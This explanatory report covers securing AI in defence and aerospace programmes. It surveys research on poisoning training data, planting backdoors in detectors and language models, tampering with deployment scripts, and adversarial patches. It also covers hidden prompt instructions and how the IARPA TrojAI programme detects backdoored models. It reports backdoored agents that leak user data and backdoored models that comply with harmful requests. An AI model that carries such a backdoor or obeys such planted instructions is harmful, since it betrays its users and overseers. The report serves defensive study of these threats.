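# Securing AI systems and their supply chains in defence and aerospace programmes

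## What an aerospace AI programme has to protect, and from whom

Military and civil aircraft programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect objects in camera images, plan flights and predict when parts will fail. These systems rely on a model, which is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns an output, such as a list of the vehicles in it with a position and a confidence score for each. Engineers write a general formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, rather than explicit rules for producing the output. They then run an optimisation program that adjusts the numbers until the outputs come close to the correct answers for a set of examples, called the training data. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has the weights file can run, study or alter the model.

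The training pipeline is the chain of data, software, hardware and people that turns raw data into a fielded model. In an aircraft programme it can run through several companies, some of which the government customer has never dealt with directly. Policymakers and researchers tend to focus on one part of the pipeline at a time. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), policymakers can easily fix on training data, as they did around 2017, and then drop it for model weights. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), a paper from a US defence and intelligence working group, complained that most work on defences looked at the finished model and neglected the stages before it.

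### Tampering and theft

Tampering is any deliberate, unauthorised change to data, code, weights or hardware that alters how a model behaves. In security terms, the system loses its integrity. An attacker can edit the weights directly, or can add or change examples in the training data that the programme's own engineers then train on, which is called data poisoning. Either method can produce a backdoor (many papers say "trojan"), which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, a detector with a backdoor might find every truck in the test images but miss any truck with a certain pattern painted on its roof.

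Theft breaches the system's confidentiality. A thief can copy the weights or training images directly, or use model extraction, which copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it or measuring its hardware. The original stays in place and keeps working, so the owner may never notice.

Protections against theft do not carry over to deception, or the reverse. Encryption stops a thief from reading a stolen file but doesn't help against a false label that someone added a year earlier. A digital signature exposes changes made to a file in transit but doesn't prevent copying. Theft can also make deception easier. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, describes evasion attacks, in which the adversary manipulates a model's input without changing the model. Full knowledge of the weights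 makes these attacks far more precise. An army with a stolen copy of the detector could test paint schemes on its trucks until the detector stopped finding them.

### The parties

The programme office is the government team that sets the requirements, pays, and is accountable for the result. It signs a contract with a prime contractor, which passes the terms down to subcontractors. A subcontractor may supply a camera, a radio or, in an AI programme, a few hundred thousand labelled images. Training takes racks of specialised processors. If the prime contractor rents them from a cloud host, the data and weights sit on the host's machines. Some programmes also buy from a general-purpose model supplier, which trains one large model for every kind of customer.

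A government authorising official has to accept the security risk of the whole assembly and permit it to operate. The website of the US Department of Defense's AI office, ai.mil, lists the identity of this official among the questions a team should ask itself. The department (DoD, which has used Department of War as a second name since September 2025) explains the official's job in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. The guide (DoD, 2025) attaches the authority to operate to the infrastructure layer, meaning the computers, storage and software that host the model. The model itself needs no such authority, but it comes with evidence of its origin, how its makers trained it, and what scans and tests found. The official therefore accepts the risk of a tampered model mostly on the basis of documents that other people wrote. Authorising officials are not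 responsible for how well the model performs, though its test results should inform their decision.

### The adversaries

A foreign intelligence service may want a copy of the model, to build a rival system or learn how to hide from this one. In a war, it may want the model to fail at a chosen time. Public reporting is mostly about copying. According to 24 Канал's *Хакери атакують ланцюг поставок дронів для України*, a Ukrainian news report of June 2026, attackers had been emailing Ukrainian defence and procurement bodies since February with what looked like a drone company's setup manual. Opening it installed programs that mapped the network, evaded antivirus software and stole data. Stolen drawings or settings for interceptor drones could let the enemy build countermeasures quickly. The attribution to Russian intelligence rests largely on who the victims were, which is suggestive but not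 conclusive.

Suppliers of general-purpose models are targets too. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA warned of aggressive Chinese "distillation", which means training a new model on another model's answers (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Attackers also use AI. In November Google described Chinese and North Korean hackers who used it to analyse stolen information and impersonate recruiters (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*).

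Criminals want money and will take whatever sells. *Hackers claim massive data theft from ESA, targeting Airbus and SpaceX documents* (ARY News, 2026) reports that a hacker under the name "888" leaked more than 200 gigabytes from the European Space Agency, and that a second group claimed another 500. The data reportedly included credentials, proprietary software and sensitive material on Airbus, SpaceX and Thales Alenia Space, so contractors lost data through a breach at their customer. Extortion against smaller manufacturers has also risen, according to an earlier Google report summarised in *Angajații din industria apărării, în vizorul hackerilor* (Sfrijan, 2026).

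Insiders already have access that an outside attacker would need to gain. An insider may sell a dataset, hold a grudge, or have been working for someone else since being hired. Sfrijan summarised Google findings that North Koreans had obtained remote IT jobs at more than 100 US companies, with the proceeds going to the regime. The aim seems to have been to earn wages, but a similar job at a labelling firm or a cloud host would also give access to the training pipeline.

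### A surveillance aircraft, stage by stage

This section uses an invented programme, with steps common to real ones, for an uncrewed surveillance aircraft. The aircraft is roughly in the class of the MQ-9 Reaper, which is remotely piloted and flies at medium altitude for long periods. An onboard computer runs an object-detection model that marks vehicles in the camera image for the operators on the ground.

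The work starts with image collection, when the programme office gives the prime contractor footage from earlier flights. Anyone who can write to that archive can add pictures, delete every picture of one type of vehicle, or instead alter the software that prepares the pictures. Smith and Ingram point out that a change to the normalisation step, which puts pixel values on a common scale, can bias a model's outputs. Anyone who can read the archive learns where the aircraft flew and how much detail their cameras resolve. Some of this footage is secret, and much of the rest may be controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is not secret but that law or policy requires its holders to protect.

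A subcontractor's staff then draw a box around each vehicle and name it. A worker needs no hacking skill to label one kind of missile launcher as a lorry, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which false labels alone were enough to plant a backdoor. The images and the list of labels have now left the prime's network, and a thief could learn from the list what the customer is looking for. Shipp and colleagues wanted a chain of custody for labels as well as for images. This usually takes the form of a provenance record, a signed account of where a dataset or model came from and what was done to it.

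The prime's engineers start with a model that someone else has trained on everyday photographs, which they download from a public host such as Hugging Face. Its maker, or anyone who tampered with it on the way, may have put a backdoor in the weights or ordinary malicious code in the file. Theft hardly matters because the file is public, but an adversary who learns which model the programme chose can download it too and practise attacks on a near relative of the fielded model. It is unclear how well those attacks would carry over, since Shipp and colleagues note that simple changes to the training procedure can spoil an attack that worked before. The engineers should record the download in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software used to build the system.

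The next step is further training on the labelled aerial images, which runs on the cloud host's machines. The images, labels, training code and weights may all be in one place for days or weeks. An intruder with write access could change any of them or replace a software library that the training code calls, and read access alone would be enough to copy the entire product.

The trained model is often too large or too slow for the onboard computer, so engineers compress it, typically by storing each weight with fewer bits. A detector with 50 million weights takes up 200 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 50 megabytes at 8. Compression changes the weights, so tests of the original model no longer strictly apply to the compressed one, and the original file's checksum can't be used to verify the compressed file. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which the compression itself triggered malicious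 behaviour. Whoever runs the conversion could also substitute another model or copy the smaller file.

A technician loads the finished model onto the aircraft. If someone swaps the model at this point, the earlier tests offer no protection unless the onboard computer checks a signature before running it. Each aircraft also now carries a copy of the model, which an adversary could take if the aircraft comes down in hostile territory. Encrypting the stored file helps, but an attacker who has the hardware can try other ways to extract the model. Smith and Ingram describe recovering whole models from unencrypted traffic on the connection to a graphics processor.

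After missions, new footage goes back to the labellers and engineers retrain the model, so every earlier opportunity for tampering or copying recurs. The adversary can also influence the training data without network access by choosing what to place in the camera's view. Shipp and colleagues describe "boiling frog" attacks on systems that train continuously on live data, in which the attacker shifts the data gradually enough to avoid raising an alarm. Those attacks targeted anomaly detectors, and a pipeline in which people label each new image should be harder to shift this way if the labellers are honest. DoD advises programmes to settle the conditions for retraining before a system enters service. It adds that a new model in an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation unless the risk has changed or the authorising official decides otherwise, so an aircraft could receive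 several new models under its original authorisation.

### A language model on the ground

A maintenance depot or planning cell may use a large language model to summarise fault reports or draft a schedule. A model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, a thousand times as much as the uncompressed detector, and it usually runs on machines that its supplier controls. When it does, the programme does not hold the weights and so can neither lose nor inspect them, but it can still lose what its staff type in and the documents they attach. An attacker can also hide an instruction in a document, which the model may treat as a command. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could leak data through the documents guiding the model.

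The supplier may update the model often, so the version the programme tested in March may be gone by June. By contrast, according to the Federal News Network commentary *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), isolated government networks get new services and their security improvements later than commercial customers do, which leaves agencies with older tools or improvised workarounds.

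Military systems require traceability, a documented history of every component. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that nobody can supply one for a commercial model built on web data and the labour of unknown workers. They suggest that armed forces may have to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models. They also argue that limiting the release of weights gives little protection, because attackers can extract training data or imitate a model using only its answers. This last argument is much stronger for a public language model than for the detector on the aircraft, which outsiders cannot easily query.

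### Why ordinary software security falls short

Programmes already know how to review source code, scan software for known flaws, and use signatures to detect changes to a file. An AI system needs all of these checks because the model sits inside ordinary software. Smith and Ingram judge that an attacker with network access will often find it more practical to break into that software than to attack the model mathematically. But none of these checks reveals what the model's weights will do. The weights are a long list of numbers, so a reviewer cannot read them and find an instruction to ignore trucks with a certain pattern. A signature is also valid if the model was poisoned before the engineers signed it.

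Testing, the natural fallback, can cover only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. A colour image 640 pixels square, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^1,228,800 different values, a number with nearly three million digits. Conventional programs also have enormous numbers of possible inputs, but a reviewer can read their logic and see that whole classes of input follow the same path. Modern models typically have no formal theory that guarantees their behaviour, as Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, and small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output. Testing a model on a thousand clean images therefore shows very little about how it will respond to an image with the trigger, and the attacker will have picked a trigger that no tester is likely to try.

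Splitting the review work among different teams leaves further gaps. Kapusta and colleagues, who work for DoD's AI office and two research organisations, give the example of a robot that passes both a penetration test and a safety review, although neither covers manipulated images. The penetration testers probe the application but never feed the model such an image, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable without considering what the image would make the robot do.

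### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments show that an attack works under stated conditions. Researchers often grant the attacker access to the data or the weights, and Smith and Ingram caution that academic attacks may fail in real-world situations. Government test programmes can measure how often a detection method finds backdoors that the organisers planted. This gives a sound error rate for those backdoors, but only weak evidence of how well the method would find ones designed by an intelligence service. Incident reports establish that incidents have occurred, but not how often, because victims who never noticed do not report. The details also often come from an interested party, such as the hackers who said how much they had stolen from the European Space Agency.

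Contract rules and official guidance set out what suppliers must or should do, but they don't show whether suppliers do it. DoD based its guide on interviews with its own specialists, in-house analysis and sources such as ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the research organisation MITRE. Its list of threats therefore reflects informed concern more than a count of actual attacks. Audits give better evidence of what suppliers do, but only at the sites and on the dates the auditors chose, and a company can meet every requirement and still train on poisoned images. Court records can contain details that no company would publish voluntarily, but a complaint gives only one side's account, and a settlement can end the case before anyone has tested that account.

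## Experiments on poisoned training data and tampered models

Since at least 2017, researchers have planted backdoors in their own models to measure how much tampering a backdoor requires and whether ordinary tests would detect it. Most of these experiments use language models or street-level photographs. Researchers have studied aerial images less, and recent outdoor tests with them mostly use printed patterns to fool models that haven't been tampered with. Applying the results to aircraft therefore involves some guesswork.

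### Measuring a poisoning attack

Start with a clean training set of n examples, each a pair (x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is the correct output. The attacker picks a trigger t and a target output y\*, adds the trigger to m of the inputs, and changes their labels to y\*. The programme then trains on the altered set. The poisoning rate is m/n. In *BadDet* (2022), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, the formula for a poisoned image is

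x′ = α·t + (1 − α)·x

and it applies to each pixel separately. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the trigger shows. If α is 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else, the trigger covers that square like a sticker. If α is 0.05 across the whole image, the trigger is a faint tint that a person might miss.

Researchers then report the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's target output. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and the attacker wants this to match the accuracy of an unpoisoned model. Suppose a poisoned detector misses 95 of 100 trucks that carry the trigger pattern, but finds 900 of 1,000 ordinary trucks where an unpoisoned detector finds 905. The attack success rate is 95%, and the loss of half a percentage point on ordinary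 trucks would look like random variation in an acceptance test.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier for US street signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. After they retrained the model for a different task, the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. This is a concern for any programme that starts from a downloaded model, as the surveillance aircraft programme did.

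### How few examples are enough

Earlier studies of language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Large models therefore seemed safer, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments).

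The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack counted as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The same number probably worked at every size because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text in their training data.

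The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In one test, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate. The models also behaved normally when given a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester whose guess was close would not have detected the backdoor.

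Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found similarly small numbers for AI agents, language models that act by calling software tools or browsing websites. They fine-tuned agents on traces, or records of the steps taken in earlier tasks. When the trigger appeared, an agent with the backdoor sent private information about the user or the task to an outside server.

| Experiment | Clean data | Planted examples | Result when the trigger appears |
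|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 260 billion tokens | 100 documents | attack fails |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | gibberish |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | 4,000 traces | 40 traces | 0% success |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | 4,000 traces | 80 traces | 1% success |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | 4,000 traces | 100 traces | 97% success |
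| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | 45,000 examples | 454 examples | 99% success |

Because the attack's success jumps between 80 and 100 poisoned traces, a filter that removed half of 100 would probably stop it. The same filter would achieve very little against 400, since it would leave 200. In one test, the best of four screening models caught 69% of the poisoned web examples, and the rest would still have been enough to give the backdoor some success.

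Boisvert and colleagues also tested attacks that don't alter the developer's dataset. In one, the developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. However, an unusually high share of the starting models' training examples was poisoned (25% or 50%), and a backdoor planted with a smaller share might fade sooner.

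Another attack hides instructions in a web page or tool that the attacker controls and that a large "teacher" model uses while collecting traces to train a smaller model. The instructions make the teacher misbehave, and the smaller model learns the misbehaviour from the traces. The same instructions worked on the smaller customer-service model 17% of the time before this training and 100% of the time afterwards. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 23% to 44%, so a buyer would have seen a clear improvement. Rewarding a poisoned agent for completing more tasks didn't remove its backdoor. The agent could leak information and still finish its task, so the reward didn't discourage the leak.

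How much of this applies to the maintenance depot's language model is uncertain. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had about an eighth as many weights as the depot's model, and making a model produce gibberish is a cruder goal than, for example, making it leave one fault out of a report. They don't know whether planting subtler behaviour takes more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether any backdoor planted at the start survives the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, so they say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack.

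### Tampering in the files around the model

A model's weights need scripts to prepare the input and present the output. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered only these scripts and their configuration files, not the training data or weights. The change took effect when a hidden marker in the script matched a code in the configuration file, so it would have been hard to spot by inspecting either file alone.

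The experiments covered fifteen language and vision-language models. The activation check gave the right answer every time, and in the five models of the main test the altered output reached the user in 91% to 100% of cases. The alterations were harmless, such as an added banner. Accuracy on a standard sentiment test fell from 91.3% to 90.8%, so the models appeared to work normally.

The near-perfect reliability is less impressive than it sounds because the attack uses an ordinary if-statement that runs after the model has finished and would work about as well with any model. It also needs someone to supply a secret key on the victim's machine at run time, which in practice requires some access to the deployment. The most important finding for an aircraft programme is that signing the weights but not the scripts and configuration files didn't stop the attack, while signing the whole bundle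 did.

On the surveillance aircraft, a configuration file might set the onboard computer to show only detections with a confidence above 0.5. Someone who raised that number to 0.95 could hide most vehicles from the operators without changing the model, and the signature on the weights would remain valid.

### Object detectors and images taken from above

Making an object vanish from a detector's output seems harder than making a language model misbehave. In experiments on traffic-sign images reported in *BadDet+* (2026), existing poisoning methods did not reliably make objects disappear across the detectors tested, even at higher poisoning rates. The attacker also had to interfere with the training procedure. Changing an object's class through poisoned data alone worked on only two types of detector, and only at poisoning rates above 50%.

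If that holds for aerial images, a dishonest labeller alone could not easily make the aircraft's detector miss trucks with a certain pattern, although someone who controlled the training code still might. But the paper introduces a competing attack, so its authors had some reason to stress the weaknesses of older ones. *CIS-BA* (2025), another paper on backdoors in detectors, cites earlier work on a backdoor triggered by a real T-shirt and on disappearance attacks that left all the labels correct. It also describes the field as being in its early stages, which is probably fair.

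The recent outdoor work with overhead images uses adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker computes for an evasion attack. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) had full knowledge of their target, a YOLOv3 detector they had trained on overhead photographs of cars. They put patches on or around three cars and filmed the cars from a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres.

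In the first setting, a patch about the size of a large poster on the car's roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. The drone results varied more, and in one sunlit test confidence stayed at 75% of normal. Strips laid around the car had worked best when Woo and Lee pasted them into images digitally, but the roof patch worked better outdoors, apparently because it was more consistently visible to the camera.

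These results are weaker than they look for two reasons. An average confidence score does not show how many cars the detector missed, and covering a car's roof with anything can confuse a detector. In the digital tests, a standard accuracy score fell from 56% to 6% with the computed roof patch, but it also fell to 20% with a random one. The outdoor measure includes this effect because it compares patched cars with bare ones.

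In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared each computed decal with a control, an ordinary object of the same size. They also restricted the decals to colours that a particular printer could produce. In simulation, viewed from nearly straight overhead, their main decal succeeded against a model that labels every pixel 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. Against four object detectors, the computed decals never beat the control object by more than 2.6 percentage points.

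The physical test used two die-cast model vehicles, photographed close up to imitate a view from the air. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated altitude range, but this is a small sample. If the true success rate were 13.3%, the decal would still fail in all 21 pairs about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.133)^21 ≈ 0.05. The simulated success rate was 12.1%, so the test can't rule out that the decal works as often as it did in simulation.

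Earlier physical tests also produced conflicting results. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Du and colleagues found that patches on and near real cars transferred to an overhead detector, while Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the attack was much harder in practice than previous work had suggested.

These heights are all well below the cruising altitude of a large surveillance drone, but whether the camera can resolve the pattern matters more than height itself. In the setup of Shrestha and colleagues, one pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal 2 metres wide was about 36 pixels across. A high-flying aircraft with a long lens could capture the same level of detail and might be vulnerable to the same patch. With a wider field of view, the pattern would blur into a few pixels and probably have no effect.

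A pattern designed for a camera does not carry over to synthetic-aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes that the aircraft collects along its flight path. Researchers have instead proposed placing metal reflectors around the target. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates such an attack and reports that nobody had physically demonstrated one against radar target recognition. The success rates in that literature are therefore predictions from physical models.

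### Whether a real attacker could get in

The hard part of these attacks is arguably getting what the researchers gave their attackers at the start, such as a place in the training set, the release of a base model, or the detector's weights. For language models, the best counterargument comes from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite. It argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset, and far more than 250 documents. This estimate describes what an attacker could do and isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

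The public can't edit a military image archive, so this argument has little bearing on the surveillance aircraft. The more relevant route for an attacker is through contractors. Souly and colleagues note that dishonest people could infiltrate the firms that supply fine-tuning data, but add that the feasibility of this is less well studied.

Attackers can reach downloaded models and software more easily, because anyone can publish a model. Arif and colleagues cite a compromised component of the PyTorch training library that stole login keys. The attacker could have used the same access to tamper with a model.

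The sceptic's objection is therefore strongest for patches. Woo and Lee say that their full access to the detector gives an upper bound on its vulnerability. An adversary without the weights would have to practise on a similar model, and the attack might not work on the real one. The objection is weakest for the base model, because the programme's own engineers bring it in from outside.

### Checking the data by hand

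A programme office might try to catch poisoned data by inspecting a sample. Suppose a labeller has poisoned 100 of the 100,000 images for the surveillance aircraft, and an inspector checks 1,000 at random. Each pick has a 99.9% chance of being clean, so the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned image is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The inspector would need about 3,000 images to reach 95%. That would take at most a few weeks of dull work, which seems worthwhile.

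The inspector also has to recognise a poisoned image. If they would recognise only one in ten, the chance of catching any in the sample of 1,000 drops to 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. Honest labelling mistakes also make poisoning harder to spot. If ordinary labellers get 1 image in 100 wrong, the sample will contain about ten innocent errors and, on average, one planted one. An inspector who finds a missile launcher labelled as a lorry would most likely correct the label and move on. If the attacker leaves all the labels correct, there is no wrong label to find. In the web experiments of Boisvert and colleagues, the trigger was in a part of the page that the agent could read but a human visitor could not see.

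Hand inspection is reasonable for a few thousand fine-tuning examples but impractical for text scraped from the web. In the customer-service experiment, 2.5% of the traces were poisoned, so a random check of 100 would have a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned trace. If the clean documents in the 13-billion-weight model's training data were as long on average as the 250 poisoned ones, a random check of 1,000 documents would have only a 0.16% chance of finding a poisoned one. Reaching 95% would require checking nearly 1.9 million.

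### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A customer who instead examines the finished model cannot always detect tampering, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. A dishonest company produces a model, h̃, that differs from the honestly trained model, h, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

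The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two models apart. More precisely, for every test D that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size), the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

must be negligible. The test may do slightly better than guessing, but the advantage has to shrink so fast as the problem grows that it is useless.

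Their first construction works on any model and hides the backdoor from customers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. It uses digital signatures, which also protect software updates. The tampered model checks each input for a valid signature hidden in its small details and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, a customer could find such an input only by forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible, so ordinary testing will not trigger the backdoor. The guarantee does not cover customers who can open up the model and look for the signature check.

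The second kind of construction is undetectable even to that customer, who may see the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The dishonest company runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points all connected to each other, inside a large random network. Nobody has proved either assumption, though cryptographers have studied both problems for a long time.

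Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be hidden from a customer with full access to a classifier, but only for learning with random Fourier features and for networks with a single hidden layer. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions goes further than these proofs. They don't establish whether a backdoor could be hidden equally well in a modern object detector, which has many layers. The proofs do rule out a general guarantee that an efficient scanner will find every backdoor in every kind of model.

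Attackers can do less with poisoned labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels. If the programme's training procedure can learn that rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with an equal number of labelled examples can learn it with the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's attempt to train it into the model fails. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. Attacker and defender both succeeded with one type of secret rule, and neither did better than chance with a much harder one.

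However, the defender needs examples that contain the trigger and are correctly marked as such. A programme is unlikely to have any until something has gone wrong, and by then it already knows it has a problem. Kaneko's proof concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Citing earlier work on detection, Goldwasser and colleagues do suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail their test for undetectability.

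Together, the two results imply that whoever runs the training is a greater concern than whoever labels the data. A dishonest labelling firm can only plant what the training procedure can learn. A cloud host could tamper with the random numbers used in training, and a supplier of a finished model could set the weights however it liked.

Fine-tuning the delivered model may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input will be. A programme that only rents computers can do better by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a mathematical proof that the host ran the training correctly, although producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone.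 This works less well when the supplier also brings the expertise and decides how to train the model, a case Goldwasser and colleagues left for future work.

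## Government test programmes for finding tampered models

The proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues rule out a scanner that finds every backdoor, but one that finds most of them would still be useful. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, began paying teams to build one in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the situation the programme had in mind, in which a buyer receives the finished weights of a model trained by someone else, with little or no view of the training data. A programme office is in much the same position when a prime contractor delivers a detection model.

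### How the tests worked

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The testers trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. In most rounds they published one set of models for practice and withheld a test set and a holdout set. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a single file, and NIST ran it on isolated machines with no network connection so that the team could not study the hidden models or assist the detector. For each model, the detector had to return a probability that it contained a backdoor. Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours and so improve their scores by trial and error, which the holdout set was meant to expose.

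The rounds started with image classifiers in June 2020 and moved to language tasks in 2021 and object detectors in 2022. Later rounds added models that recognise malicious software, agents that navigate simulated mazes and, from April 2024, large language models with up to 9 billion weights. Image classifiers and small language models make up 71% of the models, while there were only 918 object detectors and 194 large language models. The surveillance aircraft's detector and the maintenance depot's language model therefore belong to the two groups with the fewest test cases.

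Most image triggers were coloured shapes pasted into the picture, but some were colour filters over the whole image. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could change an object's label, move its box, add a false box or delete a real one. One model marked every zebra in a photograph except the one with the trigger patch. In a simulated driving task, the trigger was bystanders flanking or following the agent, which made it head for the obstacle instead of its target.

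At first IARPA ranked detectors by cross-entropy. For each model this is

−[y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

where p is the detector's probability and y is 1 for a model with a backdoor and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are very expensive. An answer of 0.9 for a clean model costs 2.3, and an answer of 1 costs infinity. Teams spent a lot of time trimming their extreme answers, which improved the score without improving detection.

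The programme later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC only measures how well a detector ranks models. A buyer still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, and a high AUC doesn't show how many false alarms that choice will cause.

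### Analysing the weights

Planting a backdoor shifts a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for the shift without running the model at all. In outline, it works like this:

1. Collect reference models similar to the one under test, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. For each layer, compute summary numbers such as the largest, smallest and average weight, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
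3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these summaries.
4. Compute the same summaries for the new model and let the classifier give a probability.

A backdoor can leave a detectable trace in a model's weights. Suppose it makes a classifier label any image with the trigger as "lorry". The final layer has one row of weights for each class, and the "lorry" row must respond to a much wider range of inputs than the others, so its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. A team from the University of California, San Diego searched for this kind of outlier.

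Another approach was to feed the weights themselves to the classifier. The units in a layer can be reordered without affecting the model's behaviour, so the 5,000th weight in one model need not correspond to the 5,000th in another. Sorting the weights by size helped with models trained from a random start, raising the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a set of digit recognisers. Sorting made detection worse when the models all came from the same pretrained model, because their weights already lined up and sorting destroyed that alignment.

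A shared starting point makes weight analysis much easier because the analyst can subtract the original weights and study only the changes. This could help with the surveillance aircraft, whose detector began as a public download. But if the download already had the backdoor, subtracting its weights would also remove the evidence.

Weight analysis is fast. One version checked all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes. However, it needs reference models, which a buyer may not have, and it is less effective on larger models, which have more room to hide a small change. Compression can also alter the weights in ways that imitate or mask a backdoor, so a detector calibrated on full-size models may be unreliable on the compressed version installed on the aircraft. An attacker who knows which statistics the buyer checks can adjust the weights to look normal. Even when the detector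 correctly flags a model, the buyer gets only a probability and has no trigger to show the supplier.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The other main method, trigger inversion, involves running the model repeatedly to try to work out what the trigger looks like. To check the aircraft's detector, a scanner could paste a patch of random colours onto clean pictures of trucks. It would then calculate how to change each pixel of the patch to make a chosen wrong answer, such as "no vehicle", more likely. It would adjust the pixels slightly in that direction and repeat the process, while trying to keep the patch small.

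If the model has a backdoor, the search should find a small patch that works on most of the pictures. In a clean model, the search should find only a larger patch or fail. The scanner repeats the search for other combinations of right and wrong answers, then evaluates the patches by their size and success rate.

The number of combinations is a serious problem for object detectors, which also consider many possible boxes in each picture. Older scanners averaged 50 hours per model, against a time limit of ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner from a team led by Purdue University, cut this to a few hundred seconds by running a few steps on every candidate and continuing only with the promising ones.

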